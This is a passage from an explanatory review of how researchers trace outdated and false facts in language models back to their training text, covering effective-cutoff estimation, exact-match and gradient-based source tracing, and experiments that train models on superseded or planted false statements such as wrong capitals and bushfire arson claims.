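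A truth probe would probably treat outdated knowledge and learned misinformation alike. "Wolf is the governor of Pennsylvania" was true when much of Llama 2's training text was written, and an unchallenged rumour would have looked true as well. The drift probe should give a high score to a claim about who is governor and a low score to one about who invented the light bulb, but this would only separate facts that change from facts that don't. It would fail on a false report about who had become governor.

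A fair test would compare stale and misinformed answers that are equally familiar and concern the same kinds of post, such as B and D for the team's coach. The posts would have to be ones the probe wasn't trained on. The test would also need a classifier that reads only the question and the answer, to show whether hidden states add information beyond that text. The hardest part is labelling the misinformed answers, because that requires showing that the false report was in the model's training text.

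## What the training text contained

A copy of a model's training text, with the date of each page, would show whether the text contained a false report that the model could have learned from. An investigator could search it for the wrong answer and check whether that answer was true when each matching page was written. With other methods, investigators have to infer this from the model's behaviour or hidden states.

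Outsiders can rarely check what a model's training text contained, because most developers keep it secret. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, attribute this secrecy to competition. The exceptions include the Pythia models and OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers published the full pretraining text. Researchers can search for sources in those models' training text, but for closed models they can mostly only estimate dates.

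### Which version of a page a model knows best

Cheng and colleagues found a way to estimate a model's effective cutoff for a source without seeing the training text. They took 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. Then they measured how well a model predicted the opening of each version, using a score called perplexity. If a text has n tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gives the i-th token a probability of pᵢ,

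perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Models tend to predict a text better if they trained on it or on close copies. For each month, Cheng and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of perplexity scores and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Because every month covers the same pages, differences in topic mostly cancel out.

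Pythia and two other model families trained on a collection called the Pile best matched Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy. RedPajama's training text included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of open training text for pages resembling the Wikipedia articles, and matched each page to the closest monthly version. In RedPajama's training text, over 80% of these pages matched versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A Common Crawl collection from 2023 contains a lot of text from years earlier, including copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. FalconRW's training text excluded Wikipedia's own site, but the model still best matched the Wikipedia of about January 2020.

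Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software can miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Many copies of a page's old versions can therefore remain, while the newest version appears once. Successfully removing duplicates can also make a model's effective cutoff earlier. The Pile included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times by design, and a Pythia model trained without those duplicates had an earlier effective cutoff.

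This helps explain why a model can give an outdated answer to a question that its training text covered. If a fact changed in 2021, RedPajama's training text probably contained both answers, with more copies of the old one. But an effective cutoff can't date a model's knowledge of a single fact, because it is an average over many pages. Cheng and colleagues found that results became less consistent when they used only 50 pages.

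*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* compared this method's dates with the training cutoffs of 13 models and found an average gap of 2.71 years. For OLMo2 7B, the method gave September 2018, and the cutoff was December 2023. These gaps aren't simply errors, since a model trained on text from 2023 can still fit the 2018 version of Wikipedia best. The page versions that Cheng and colleagues collected also stop in April 2023, so the method can't give a later date.

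The same paper describes another method that estimates the training cutoff more closely. It gives a model openings like "In 2021 there" and finds the first year for which the model is more likely to continue with a present or future verb ("is", "will") than a past one ("was"). The estimates were off by about 10 months on average. Verb tense is therefore a better guide than page versions to when the training text ended, though page versions are better for estimating how old a model's knowledge of a particular source is.

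### Comparing stated and measured dates

Both methods need the probabilities that a model gives to words, which companies don't always reveal. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses only the models' answers. Its test has 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. DeepSeek-V3 drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports, and people kept the ones that nobody could reliably have answered before the news came out. One question is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

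DeepSeek-V3 also scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it matched the correct answer. Pęzik and colleagues put the scores in date order and used an algorithm to find the points where the average changed abruptly. The table compares these breaks with the developer's stated cutoff and the date the model gave when asked.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured break or breaks |
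|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October or November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

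(Pęzik and colleagues give both dates for Grok-4's own answer.)

Models do not reliably report their own training cutoffs. GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, almost three years before the date OpenAI gives. September 2021 was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, so the newer model may have learned the date from text about older versions of ChatGPT, in which case its reply would itself be a kind of outdated answer.

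Claude Sonnet 4's scores have two breaks, averaging 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic first trained the model on text up to early 2023 and later added a smaller amount of newer text. Training in stages can change the year a model treats as the present. After OLMo2 7B had a second stage of pretraining on a smaller, more selective collection, the year implied by its verb tenses moved from 2022 to 2024.

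But Claude's refusals point to another explanation. It declined to answer 28.7% of questions in the first period and 46.8% in the second. If a refusal scores zero, its average on the questions it did answer was

1.25 / 0.713 ≈ 1.75 in the first period, and 0.93 / 0.532 ≈ 1.75 in the second.

Claude's answers about events after February 2023 were as good as its answers about earlier ones, so the whole drop came from refusals. Claude may have learned about fewer of the later events, or fine-tuning may have made it more likely to refuse questions about them.

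The date of the first break is also suspicious. At least eleven models from nine developers had their first break on 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all stopped collecting text in the same week. The later questions may be harder, or the web archives these companies share may cover later events less well. GPT-4o and Grok-4 show no break at that point, so harder questions can't fully explain the pattern.

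Model size also matters. Google gives the same cutoff for two sizes of Gemma 3, but the smaller one had a single break, in January 2024. It had learned so little about the news that its average score was only 0.36 even before the break.

Some developers now publish more than one cutoff date. According to *FinCutBench* (2026), Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of its training data. The paper's own test also put the limit at February. The five-month difference fits the gradual decline in accuracy on newer medical guidelines and may likewise reflect how little people had written about the latest events. *FinCutBench* found no stated cutoff for the four Qwen models it tested.

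When a model's knowledge fades gradually, its measured cutoff depends on the accuracy threshold the tester chooses. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) sets the cutoff at the last quarter in which a model's accuracy stays above the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and chance. If a model got 90% of the 2015–2020 questions right and guessing would get 50%, the threshold would be 70%. The model would still know a good deal about events after the cutoff.

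### Searching for an answer word for word

When the training text is public, researchers can search it for a particular answer. Infini-gram, a search engine released in 2024, counts how often an exact sequence of tokens appears in trillions of tokens of text. Its index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. The places where "governor of Pennsylvania" begins are next to each other in the list, so the program can count them without scanning the rest of the text.

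In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) used this index to trace whole replies from OLMo models. Their system finds the longest stretches of a reply that appear word for word in the training text, keeps the most distinctive ones and fetches up to ten documents for each. It searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the system found the same words in the training text and could link to the web page they came from, so a user could judge whether the page was reliable. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output or supports the claim.

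Exact search also misses many copies. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, explains that a count is a minimum, because a copy with a different quotation mark or line break won't match. A 140-word paragraph typically returns zero matches even when the training text contains many copies of the book it comes from. A failed query can also look like a count of zero, so Nik Khah began each batch of searches with a sentence known to be in the training text.

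Paraphrase is a bigger problem for facts. A page that says "Governor Wolf signed the bill" supports the claim "Wolf is the governor", but a search for the exact words of the claim won't find it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found the same weakness in computer code. After the researchers renamed the variables, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source first for longer passages. According to *LMEnt* (2025), identifying the people and things mentioned in a text works better than matching strings for estimating how often a fact appears.

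For a closed model, an outsider might try to infer whether a sentence was in the training text from how easily the model predicts it. Nik Khah tested this on OLMo 2, for which the true number of copies is available. For ordinary sentences from six novels, the test separated sentences in the training text from near-copies that weren't in it with an AUROC of only 0.60. It did no better on sentences with hundreds of copies than on those with a handful. The AUROC reached 0.83 for famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, but famous lines may be easy to predict for other reasons.

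Nik Khah also changed one word in each of 92 sentences. The model usually preferred the original, but by about the same amount whether the training text contained it once or a hundred times, apparently because the author's word was the better choice. So a model's preference for "D is the new coach" over "E is the new coach" doesn't show that it trained on the first sentence. Cheng and colleagues' method partly avoids this weakness by averaging over thousands of pages.

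### Why influential documents often don't contain the fact

A search can find the documents that contain an answer, but it can't show whether they affected the model. Influence methods try to estimate that effect. The most direct test would be to train the model again without a document and see whether its answer changed, but this takes far too much computation for a large model. Researchers instead compare gradients. The gradient of a piece of text is a list of numbers, one for each of the model's weights. Each number shows how much the model's prediction error on that text would change if that weight changed slightly. If a document and an answer have similar gradients, training on the document should also make the answer more likely.

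Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed a method of this kind called TrackStar. They compress each gradient to about 65,000 numbers and adjust it so that a few highly variable weights don't dominate. With d for the document's adjusted gradient and a for the answer's, the score is

influence = (d · a) / (|d| |a|).

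Suppose a model had only two weights and the answer's gradient was (3, 4). A document with gradient (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while one with gradient (4, −3) would score 0.

Chang and colleagues used a model with 8 billion weights and searched all 365 million passages in its training text for 5,415 facts. They compared TrackStar with BM25, an ordinary keyword search. To check influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They averaged this increase over the top ten passages.

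| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the fact, but the passages TrackStar retrieved had over twice the effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences labelled as containing the fact had less effect than the ones TrackStar retrieved.

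Some of the influential passages seem to have trained the model to produce a certain kind of answer. The model correctly completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", but the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases a model guesses from associations, like those between names and nationalities.

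In a set of 1,592 questions that the model got wrong, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer 28.5% of the time, but many of those answers were correct alternatives. For example, the answer key listed Ricky Gervais as a comedian and the model called him an actor, which he also is. A much larger share of the passages matched only part of the question or answer, so the model was often guessing. When it wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one influential passage contained nothing false to correct. It was a web notice repeating that an entry was "only available in English".

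A high influence score is therefore not enough to attribute a false answer to a source. The passage must also contain the false claim, which an investigator can check by reading it. A low score doesn't rule out a source either, because TrackStar uses gradients from the finished model, and the passages that taught a common fact may have small gradients once the model has learned it well. The results might be better for newer models, since Chang and colleagues found that influential passages contained the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer.

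Removing the documents thought to cause a behaviour is a stronger test, but it sometimes has little effect. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a small model that sometimes wrote toxic text. Removing the 10% of training documents scored as most influential on this behaviour reduced it by no more than 10%. The scores partly reflected common function words and odd words in harmless text.

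### A worked count

Counting the documents supporting each possible answer is cruder but easier to interpret. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) supports this approach, finding that how often a fact appeared strongly predicted whether a model recalled it. The drift probe also worked best on facts with many dated mentions. Age also seems to matter. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of new Korean words, found that models did better on older words even after it controlled for the number of mentions.

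The counts below are invented and use the coaches from the earlier examples. C replaced B at the end of June 2023, the false reports that D had got the job followed in July, and E coaches a rival club. Each count is the number of documents a search finds with a phrase naming that person as the team's coach, grouped by when the documents were written.

| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | Jan–June 2023 | July–Dec 2023 | 2024 | Total |
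|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 400 | 450 | 250 | 60 | 40 | 1,200 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 310 | 460 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that names B is probably giving an outdated answer. Of the 1,200 documents for B, 1,100 (92%) date from when B had the job, and the other 100 were already out of date when written. If the training text ended in December 2022, it contained no answer but B, so the model couldn't have learned about C. If it ended in December 2024, it contained 460 documents for C but more than twice as many for B.

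The documents supporting D all date from after C took over, so none was ever true, as expected if the model learned misinformation. No documents support E, which suggests that the model made up the answer, provided that the search covered nicknames and other phrasings. A second search might find E's name near the team's in 200 match reports, which would explain the guess, much as the passage about the wrong Alemayehu did.

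However, the count for D is misleading. Suppose the investigator reads a random 100 of the 400 documents and finds that 85 quote the report to deny it, with sentences like "Claims that D is the new coach are false." Then only about 15% of the 400, or 60 documents, support D. The raw count made D look almost as well supported as C, but C has over seven times as many supporting documents. If the model still names D, the false report is a possible but much less convincing source of the error. The denials may also have contributed, since they repeatedly put D's name next to the team's, but counting documents can't show whether they did.

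Recorded dates can also be wrong, because a crawler that visited an old page in 2024 will often date it 2024. This would move some of B's documents into the last column and make them look as if they were already false when written. Similarly, 60 articles supporting D might all reprint one news agency story. Whether they count as 60 documents or one depends on how many copies the developer removed before training.

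### Tracing "vegetative electron microscopy"

Outsiders have partly reconstructed the history of "vegetative electron microscopy", a nonsense term that resembles the name of a real technique, scanning electron microscopy. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist flagged the term in a published paper in November 2022. The software engineer Alexander Magazinov then suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, with "vegetative" on the left opposite "electron microscopy" on the right. A program that ignored the gap between the columns would have joined the words.

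Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, found this fault in the digitised versions of two papers from the 1950s. They also found the term in two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, where it was probably a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

To find out when language models picked up the term "vegetative electron microscopy", Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the term, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT didn't. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still made the error. By comparing what was publicly known about each model's training text, the researchers identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

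The origin of the term is well supported, but the link to Common Crawl is an inference, because the researchers couldn't search GPT-3's training text. GPT-3 is also much larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more, so GPT-2 might have failed to produce the term even if its training text had contained it. With an open model, a researcher could search its training text for the exact phrase and read every document that contained it.

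This case was unusually easy to trace because a model is unlikely to invent those three words together by chance, and the term was never correct, so it can't be an outdated answer. A wrong name for a coach is harder to trace, since the model could have invented it or the person could have held the job in the past. Removing the term from future training text would be awkward because, as Snoswell and colleagues point out, a filter that deleted every page containing it would also delete the articles explaining that it is a mistake.

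## Experiments that train models on superseded or false statements

Outsiders can't search most models' training text, so some researchers supply the text themselves. They train one copy of a model on true statements and another on false or newer ones, then ask both the same questions. If everything else is equal, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the difference in training text.

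These experiments differ from ordinary training. Few researchers can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most continue training a small one. Many use invented facts because the model may have already learned a real one. They also tend to repeat false statements far more often than such statements appear on the web. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training on text that consisted only of statements about the test facts, 10% to 100% of them false. Results from such heavy exposure show which effects are possible, but not how common they are in ordinary training.

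### Six months of Wikipedia edits

The most realistic test of superseded facts used Wikipedia's own edits. In *Carpe Diem*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) trained T5, an older Google model with 737 million weights, on all of Wikipedia as of February 2023, then month by month until August on articles that editors had substantially changed. GPT-3.5 compared the old and new versions of edited passages and wrote questions with two answers, one outdated and one updated. The resulting benchmark, EvolvingQA, scores models on both answers, so a model that kept up perfectly would score zero on the outdated ones.

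The table gives the August results as percentages of exact matches. The last row is for a version of the model that could read passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

| | Outdated answer | Updated answer | Unchanged facts: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the monthly training | 2.65 | 2.33 | 5.17 |
| After six months of training | 2.10 | 2.05 | 3.11 |
| With retrieved passages | 4.28 | 21.33 | 40.00 |

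Kim and colleagues conclude that the models neither learned the updates nor forgot the outdated answers. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to judge because the model knew so few outdated answers to begin with. Before the monthly training, it gave the August answers almost as often as the outdated ones, though it had not read the August edits. Some of these were educated guesses, and some questions revealed their own answers. When the model had to choose between the outdated and updated answers for August, it picked the outdated one 53.5% of the time before the monthly training and 52.4% after, both close to chance.

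The labels are also imperfect because, as in DYNAMICQA, some edits correct mistakes. In an example that Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an article said Alaska would be the 16th largest country if it were independent, and a month later the figure was changed to 17th. Alaska's area hadn't changed, so one of the figures was presumably wrong from the start. A model that answers "16th" may be repeating an old mistake, but the benchmark would count the answer as outdated.

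Kim and colleagues investigated why updates had so little effect. Passages with updated facts had much smaller gradients than passages with entirely new ones, so they changed the model's weights less. The researchers suggest that an updated passage looks so much like the old version that the model already predicts most of it well. The model had particular trouble with updated numbers and dates, getting almost none of them right. Adding "As of May 2023" to the questions made its answers worse, and it often just repeated the date. Dates in the question had helped the models tested on Vietnam's provinces, but those models were much newer than T5.

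### Accepting the old answer and the new one

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, avoided the low scores by inventing 150 facts and repeating them until most of their models had learned them. One invented fact was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models, each with 3 to 14 billion weights, on ten differently worded sentences for each fact.

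The researchers tested separately whether a model could name the cure (generation) and whether it could judge if a proposed cure was correct (verification). Some of the proposed cures were wrong, so a model couldn't score well by always saying yes. All eight models learned to verify facts before they could generate them. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score.

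The researchers then changed the answers by rewriting every training sentence. The models soon gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked whether each answer was correct, they said yes to both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and attribute it to the lack of any statement in the new sentences that the old answer was no longer true. Real updates often omit this too. For example, a report that C is the new coach may not mention B.

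The form of the question can therefore change the diagnosis. A model in this state would name C when asked who the coach is, but would accept B if the user suggested it. EvolveQA found a different mismatch, in which models picked the current answer from a list but gave the outdated one when writing their own. This difference may be due to the amount of training text that supports each answer. Every sentence that Davidson and colleagues used after the change gave the new answer, while a great deal of web text still gives the old one.

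Commercial models also verify some facts better than they generate them. For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time.

Davidson and colleagues used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, to look for a multi-verse state in these models. They asked GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 whether a particular song had held a particular rank in a particular week. The models wrongly accepted songs that had held that rank in a neighbouring week more often than random songs from the top ten. The effect was strongest one week away and faded by five weeks. But for Gemini 3 Flash, it was about as strong for later weeks as for earlier ones, so the model may just have been confusing dates. GPT 5.4 accepted songs from earlier weeks more often than songs from later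 ones, which is better evidence that old answers persist.

Researchers update a fact and plant a falsehood in the same way, by training the model to replace one answer with another, and the new sentences don't show whether the world changed. Truth probes had the same problem when they classified planted falsehoods as true. If training does favour true statements over false ones, the reason must be how the statements are written or how they fit with the rest of the text.

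### Random errors and consistent ones

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether it matters if the errors in training data are consistent. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

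The usual way to score such a model is to compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This is unfair when the errors can take many forms. Suppose there are four possible wrong answers, and a model merely copies the frequencies in its training text. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.125. The correct answer beats any single wrong one by four to one, though the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov instead compares the correct answer with all the possible wrong ones together:

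share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)).

In the example this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5, so a model that only copies frequencies always scores 50%.

The correct answer's share against random errors was 59.0% in a model with 86 million weights. It would have been 77.6% if the correct answer had been compared only with the wrong answer that had appeared in training. Smaller models scored below 50%, but their scores are hard to interpret because they also gave a lot of probability to answers that had never appeared in their training text.

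The share was between 43.5% and 48.8% across four model sizes when the false solutions followed a consistent rule. It was slightly below half because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. With solutions of equal length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. Training reduced the weight of random errors somewhat but did not filter out the consistent ones.

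An earlier version of the paper explained this difference in terms of compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, and one rule takes less space to store than thousands of unrelated errors. A single false rule may take no more space than the true one, so training would not favour either.

Krestnikov designed two experiments to confirm this explanation, and has since withdrawn both as evidence for it. In the first, he increased the number of false rules and picked one at random for each problem. The model ranked the correct answer higher in 47% of pairs with one false rule and in 79% with two. But the correct answer's share of the total probability was almost unchanged, at 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two. The apparent improvement came from splitting the wrong answers' probability among more forms.

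The second experiment used a single false rule and varied how much space it took to store by giving it a table of 1 to 64 constants. As the table grew, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when compared only with the one wrong answer in the training text, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when compared with every answer the rule could have produced. A model that hadn't memorised the table spread its probability over several entries, so each wrong answer looked weak on its own. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the work, not as something the experiments measured.

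The rule with one constant is an exception to the main finding. Although the rule was perfectly consistent, models of every size assigned more than half the probability to the correct answer. Krestnikov has no full explanation for this result.

A later experiment, with models of up to 3.08 billion weights, suggests that the predictability of the errors matters. The correct answer's share was about 55–57% when the errors were random, but about 43–45% when a visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared. The models may have shifted towards the false answers or just become less sure of the correct one. At one model size where Krestnikov compared the two answers directly, the correct answer was still almost twice as probable as the wrong answer used in training.

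The model preferred consistent errors more often when they were more frequent. It ranked the false answer higher in 72% of pairs when the false rule produced 60% of the solutions, and in 90% of pairs when the rule produced 80%. Krestnikov also tested consistent errors in ordinary prose by replacing names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, for example changing every "France" to "Japan". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text showed no preference for the originals.

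A popular myth is more like a consistent error than a random one, because thousands of pages repeat it in the same form. This may be why models learn myths but not most one-off mistakes. The comparison is loose, since a maths rule applies to many problems while the Edison myth concerns one fact. Krestnikov also makes no claims about commercial models.

### Formal text and agreement with the majority

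The way a falsehood is written also affects whether a model learns it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies in different styles. Olivia Hamilton, for example, might be born in Nanjing in a newspaper-style biography and in Paris in a novel-style one. After training Llama 2 7B on both, they checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability. Each fact had two versions, so a model with no preference for either style would favor each about 50% of the time.

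| Styles compared | Cases in which the first style's version was more probable |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The model favoured formal writing even when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it wasn't just matching their style. Larger Pythia models favoured newspaper style over social media style more strongly than smaller ones did. This complicates the prediction that larger models repeat more myths, because they may also learn to give less weight to the kinds of text in which myths circulate.

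Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal text because it usually agrees with the rest of their training data. To test this, they attached the names of made-up newspapers to the biographies. For some people, they added other texts that mostly supported one group of newspapers. For the rest, the training data contained only the two conflicting versions. The trained model favoured the well-supported newspapers for those people too. Giving newspaper-style and novel-style text equal support removed the model's preference for newspaper style, and giving the novel style nine supporting texts for every one that supported the newspaper style reversed it.

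The biographies were invented and the model had already been pretrained, so the size of the effect in ordinary training is unknown. If the effect carries over, a model would tend to favor a false newspaper report that D is the coach over a correction on social media. Favoring the majority claim could also lead a model to keep outdated facts when older text outnumbers newer text.

Style also affects how models respond to false claims in prompts. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested 20 models on more than 3.4 million prompts containing health misinformation, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*. Dennstädt writes in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted claims worded like a doctor's more readily than claims worded like social media posts. The test didn't change what the models had learned, so it shows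 only that they respond to similar cues in prompts.

### A false capital and the decisions based on it

Most of these experiments test how a model handles the fact it was trained on. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether a falsehood also affects decisions that depend on the fact. They trained pairs of models on nearly identical text. One model in each pair was trained on true statements about certain capitals, and the other on false ones, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In the main comparison, each false capital appeared in 1,000 added statements.

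In a direct test, Tian and Rizoiu compared the probabilities that the models gave the true and false capitals after prompts asking for the capital. They then had the models play a guessing game. Each board has cards for eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. Each card appears in a different combination of these groups of four, and a program picks the card whose combination best fits the answers. Any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, so the program can correct one wrong answer. The model isn't shown the board and the program's rule never changes, so a different pick can only come from different answers.

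The table gives percentages for four of the eight models. The arrows run from truthful training to false training.

| Model | Direct test: false capital | Game: false capital | Game: true capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |

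All four models gave the false capital almost every time in the direct test, but seldom chose it in the game. Most of this gap appeared as soon as the question changed. When a question separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false one on only 42.4% of boards; after truthful training, it did so on about 28%. Unlike the game's questions, the direct test resembled the sentences in the training text.

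Training on false statements also caused errors that had no obvious link to the falsehood. Gemma's score fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best match may be a third city. A tester who saw only that third city would probably call it a guess.

### Why a correct answer doesn't clear a model

When trained on 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the smallest model still gave the true capital in the direct test for 15 of 33 combinations of country and training run, so these facts had apparently survived the false training. Yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the choice changed from the true capital to the false one. For the same facts, two truthfully trained models differed in this way on only about 3 boards.

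The direct test missed this because it records only which capital is ahead, not by how much. For the facts that passed, false training cut the true capital's lead from a factor of roughly 100 million per token to about 1.16. A small change in the wording or the task could then put the false capital ahead. After Tian and Rizoiu allowed for ordinary disagreement between truthful models, the facts that passed were linked to changed decisions on 6.1% of boards, almost as many as the 6.6% for the facts that failed. These estimates have wide margins of error because they are based on so few countries.

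A falsehood can also appear only when the model has to use the fact in its answer. One model answered correctly that Chile's currency is the Chilean peso. When asked to name the capital first, it wrote Berlin and then gave the currency as the euro. Only four prompts met all the conditions for a clean comparison, so the result shows that this error can happen but not how often.

The models trained on true statements also help separate the effect of false text from the effect of extra training. Qwen3.5 9B's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 77.35% to 72.97% after training on false statements about one capital, and to 73.28% after the same amount of training on true statements. So the falsehoods explain at most a small part of the loss.

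### Bushfire posts and the arson story

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, including cautions, and 24 had been charged with deliberately lighting fires.

The researchers trained copies of a Qwen model (Qwen3.5 in the paper's main text, Qwen2.5 1.5B in its appendix) on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training text, compared with about 35% in the capital experiments on the smallest models. The researchers then asked each model 12 questions about the fires, none of which contained the false claim, and ran the experiment three times. The models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of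 36 after corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The three runs produced 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12. Thirteen of the 15 answered questions that didn't mention arson.

Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others referred to 13, 18 or 133 arrests. To any method that matches answers to a list of known false claims, "13 people were arrested for arson" would look like a fabrication because it matches neither the police figures nor the posts. But the model learned the claim about arrests from misinformation and invented only the number.

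The researchers wrote passages that varied the number and the wording separately to find out which part of the posts caused which error in the model.

| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

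The models learned the number and the story about arrests separately, so a check for this falsehood has to cover both. A number alone is also weak evidence of where an answer came from. With more training on the original posts, the models nearly stopped answering 183 and often answered 133 instead. But models trained on neutral text, and never on the posts, often answered 133 too.

### What truthful correction restored

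Tian and Rizoiu then tried to undo the false training in the capital experiments. More training on text that left out the affected countries didn't help. In one version, the false capital came up at the start of 121 of 165 answers before this extra training and 146 afterwards. Training on true statements about the same countries did restore the direct answers, and the models then favoured the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons.

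In the experiment where false statements had replaced the true ones, the models averaged 10.8% on the game after correction, slightly below the 12.5% expected from picking cards at random. Models trained only on true statements scored 88.4% after the same correction. Tian and Rizoiu say that correction restored the fact but not the decisions based on it.

The falsely trained models scored between 81.1% and 93.5% in the game before the correction, so the correction seems to have damaged their play. The old falsehood didn't cause most of their errors, since they chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards. Their yes-or-no answers had become close to random. The earlier false training still mattered, because the truthfully trained models handled the same correction well.

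This result comes from three runs of one small model. Tian and Rizoiu planned to test nine combinations of model and type of fact, but six failed an entry test, and in two others even the truthfully trained models did poorly after more training. The result was weaker when false statements had appeared beside the true ones instead of replacing them, which is closer to how misinformation appears on the web. In that case, correction brought the direct answers to 98.8% and lowered the game score from 88.8% to 82.7%, but the corrected models did not differ consistently from truthful models given the same extra training.

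### Small amounts of medical misinformation

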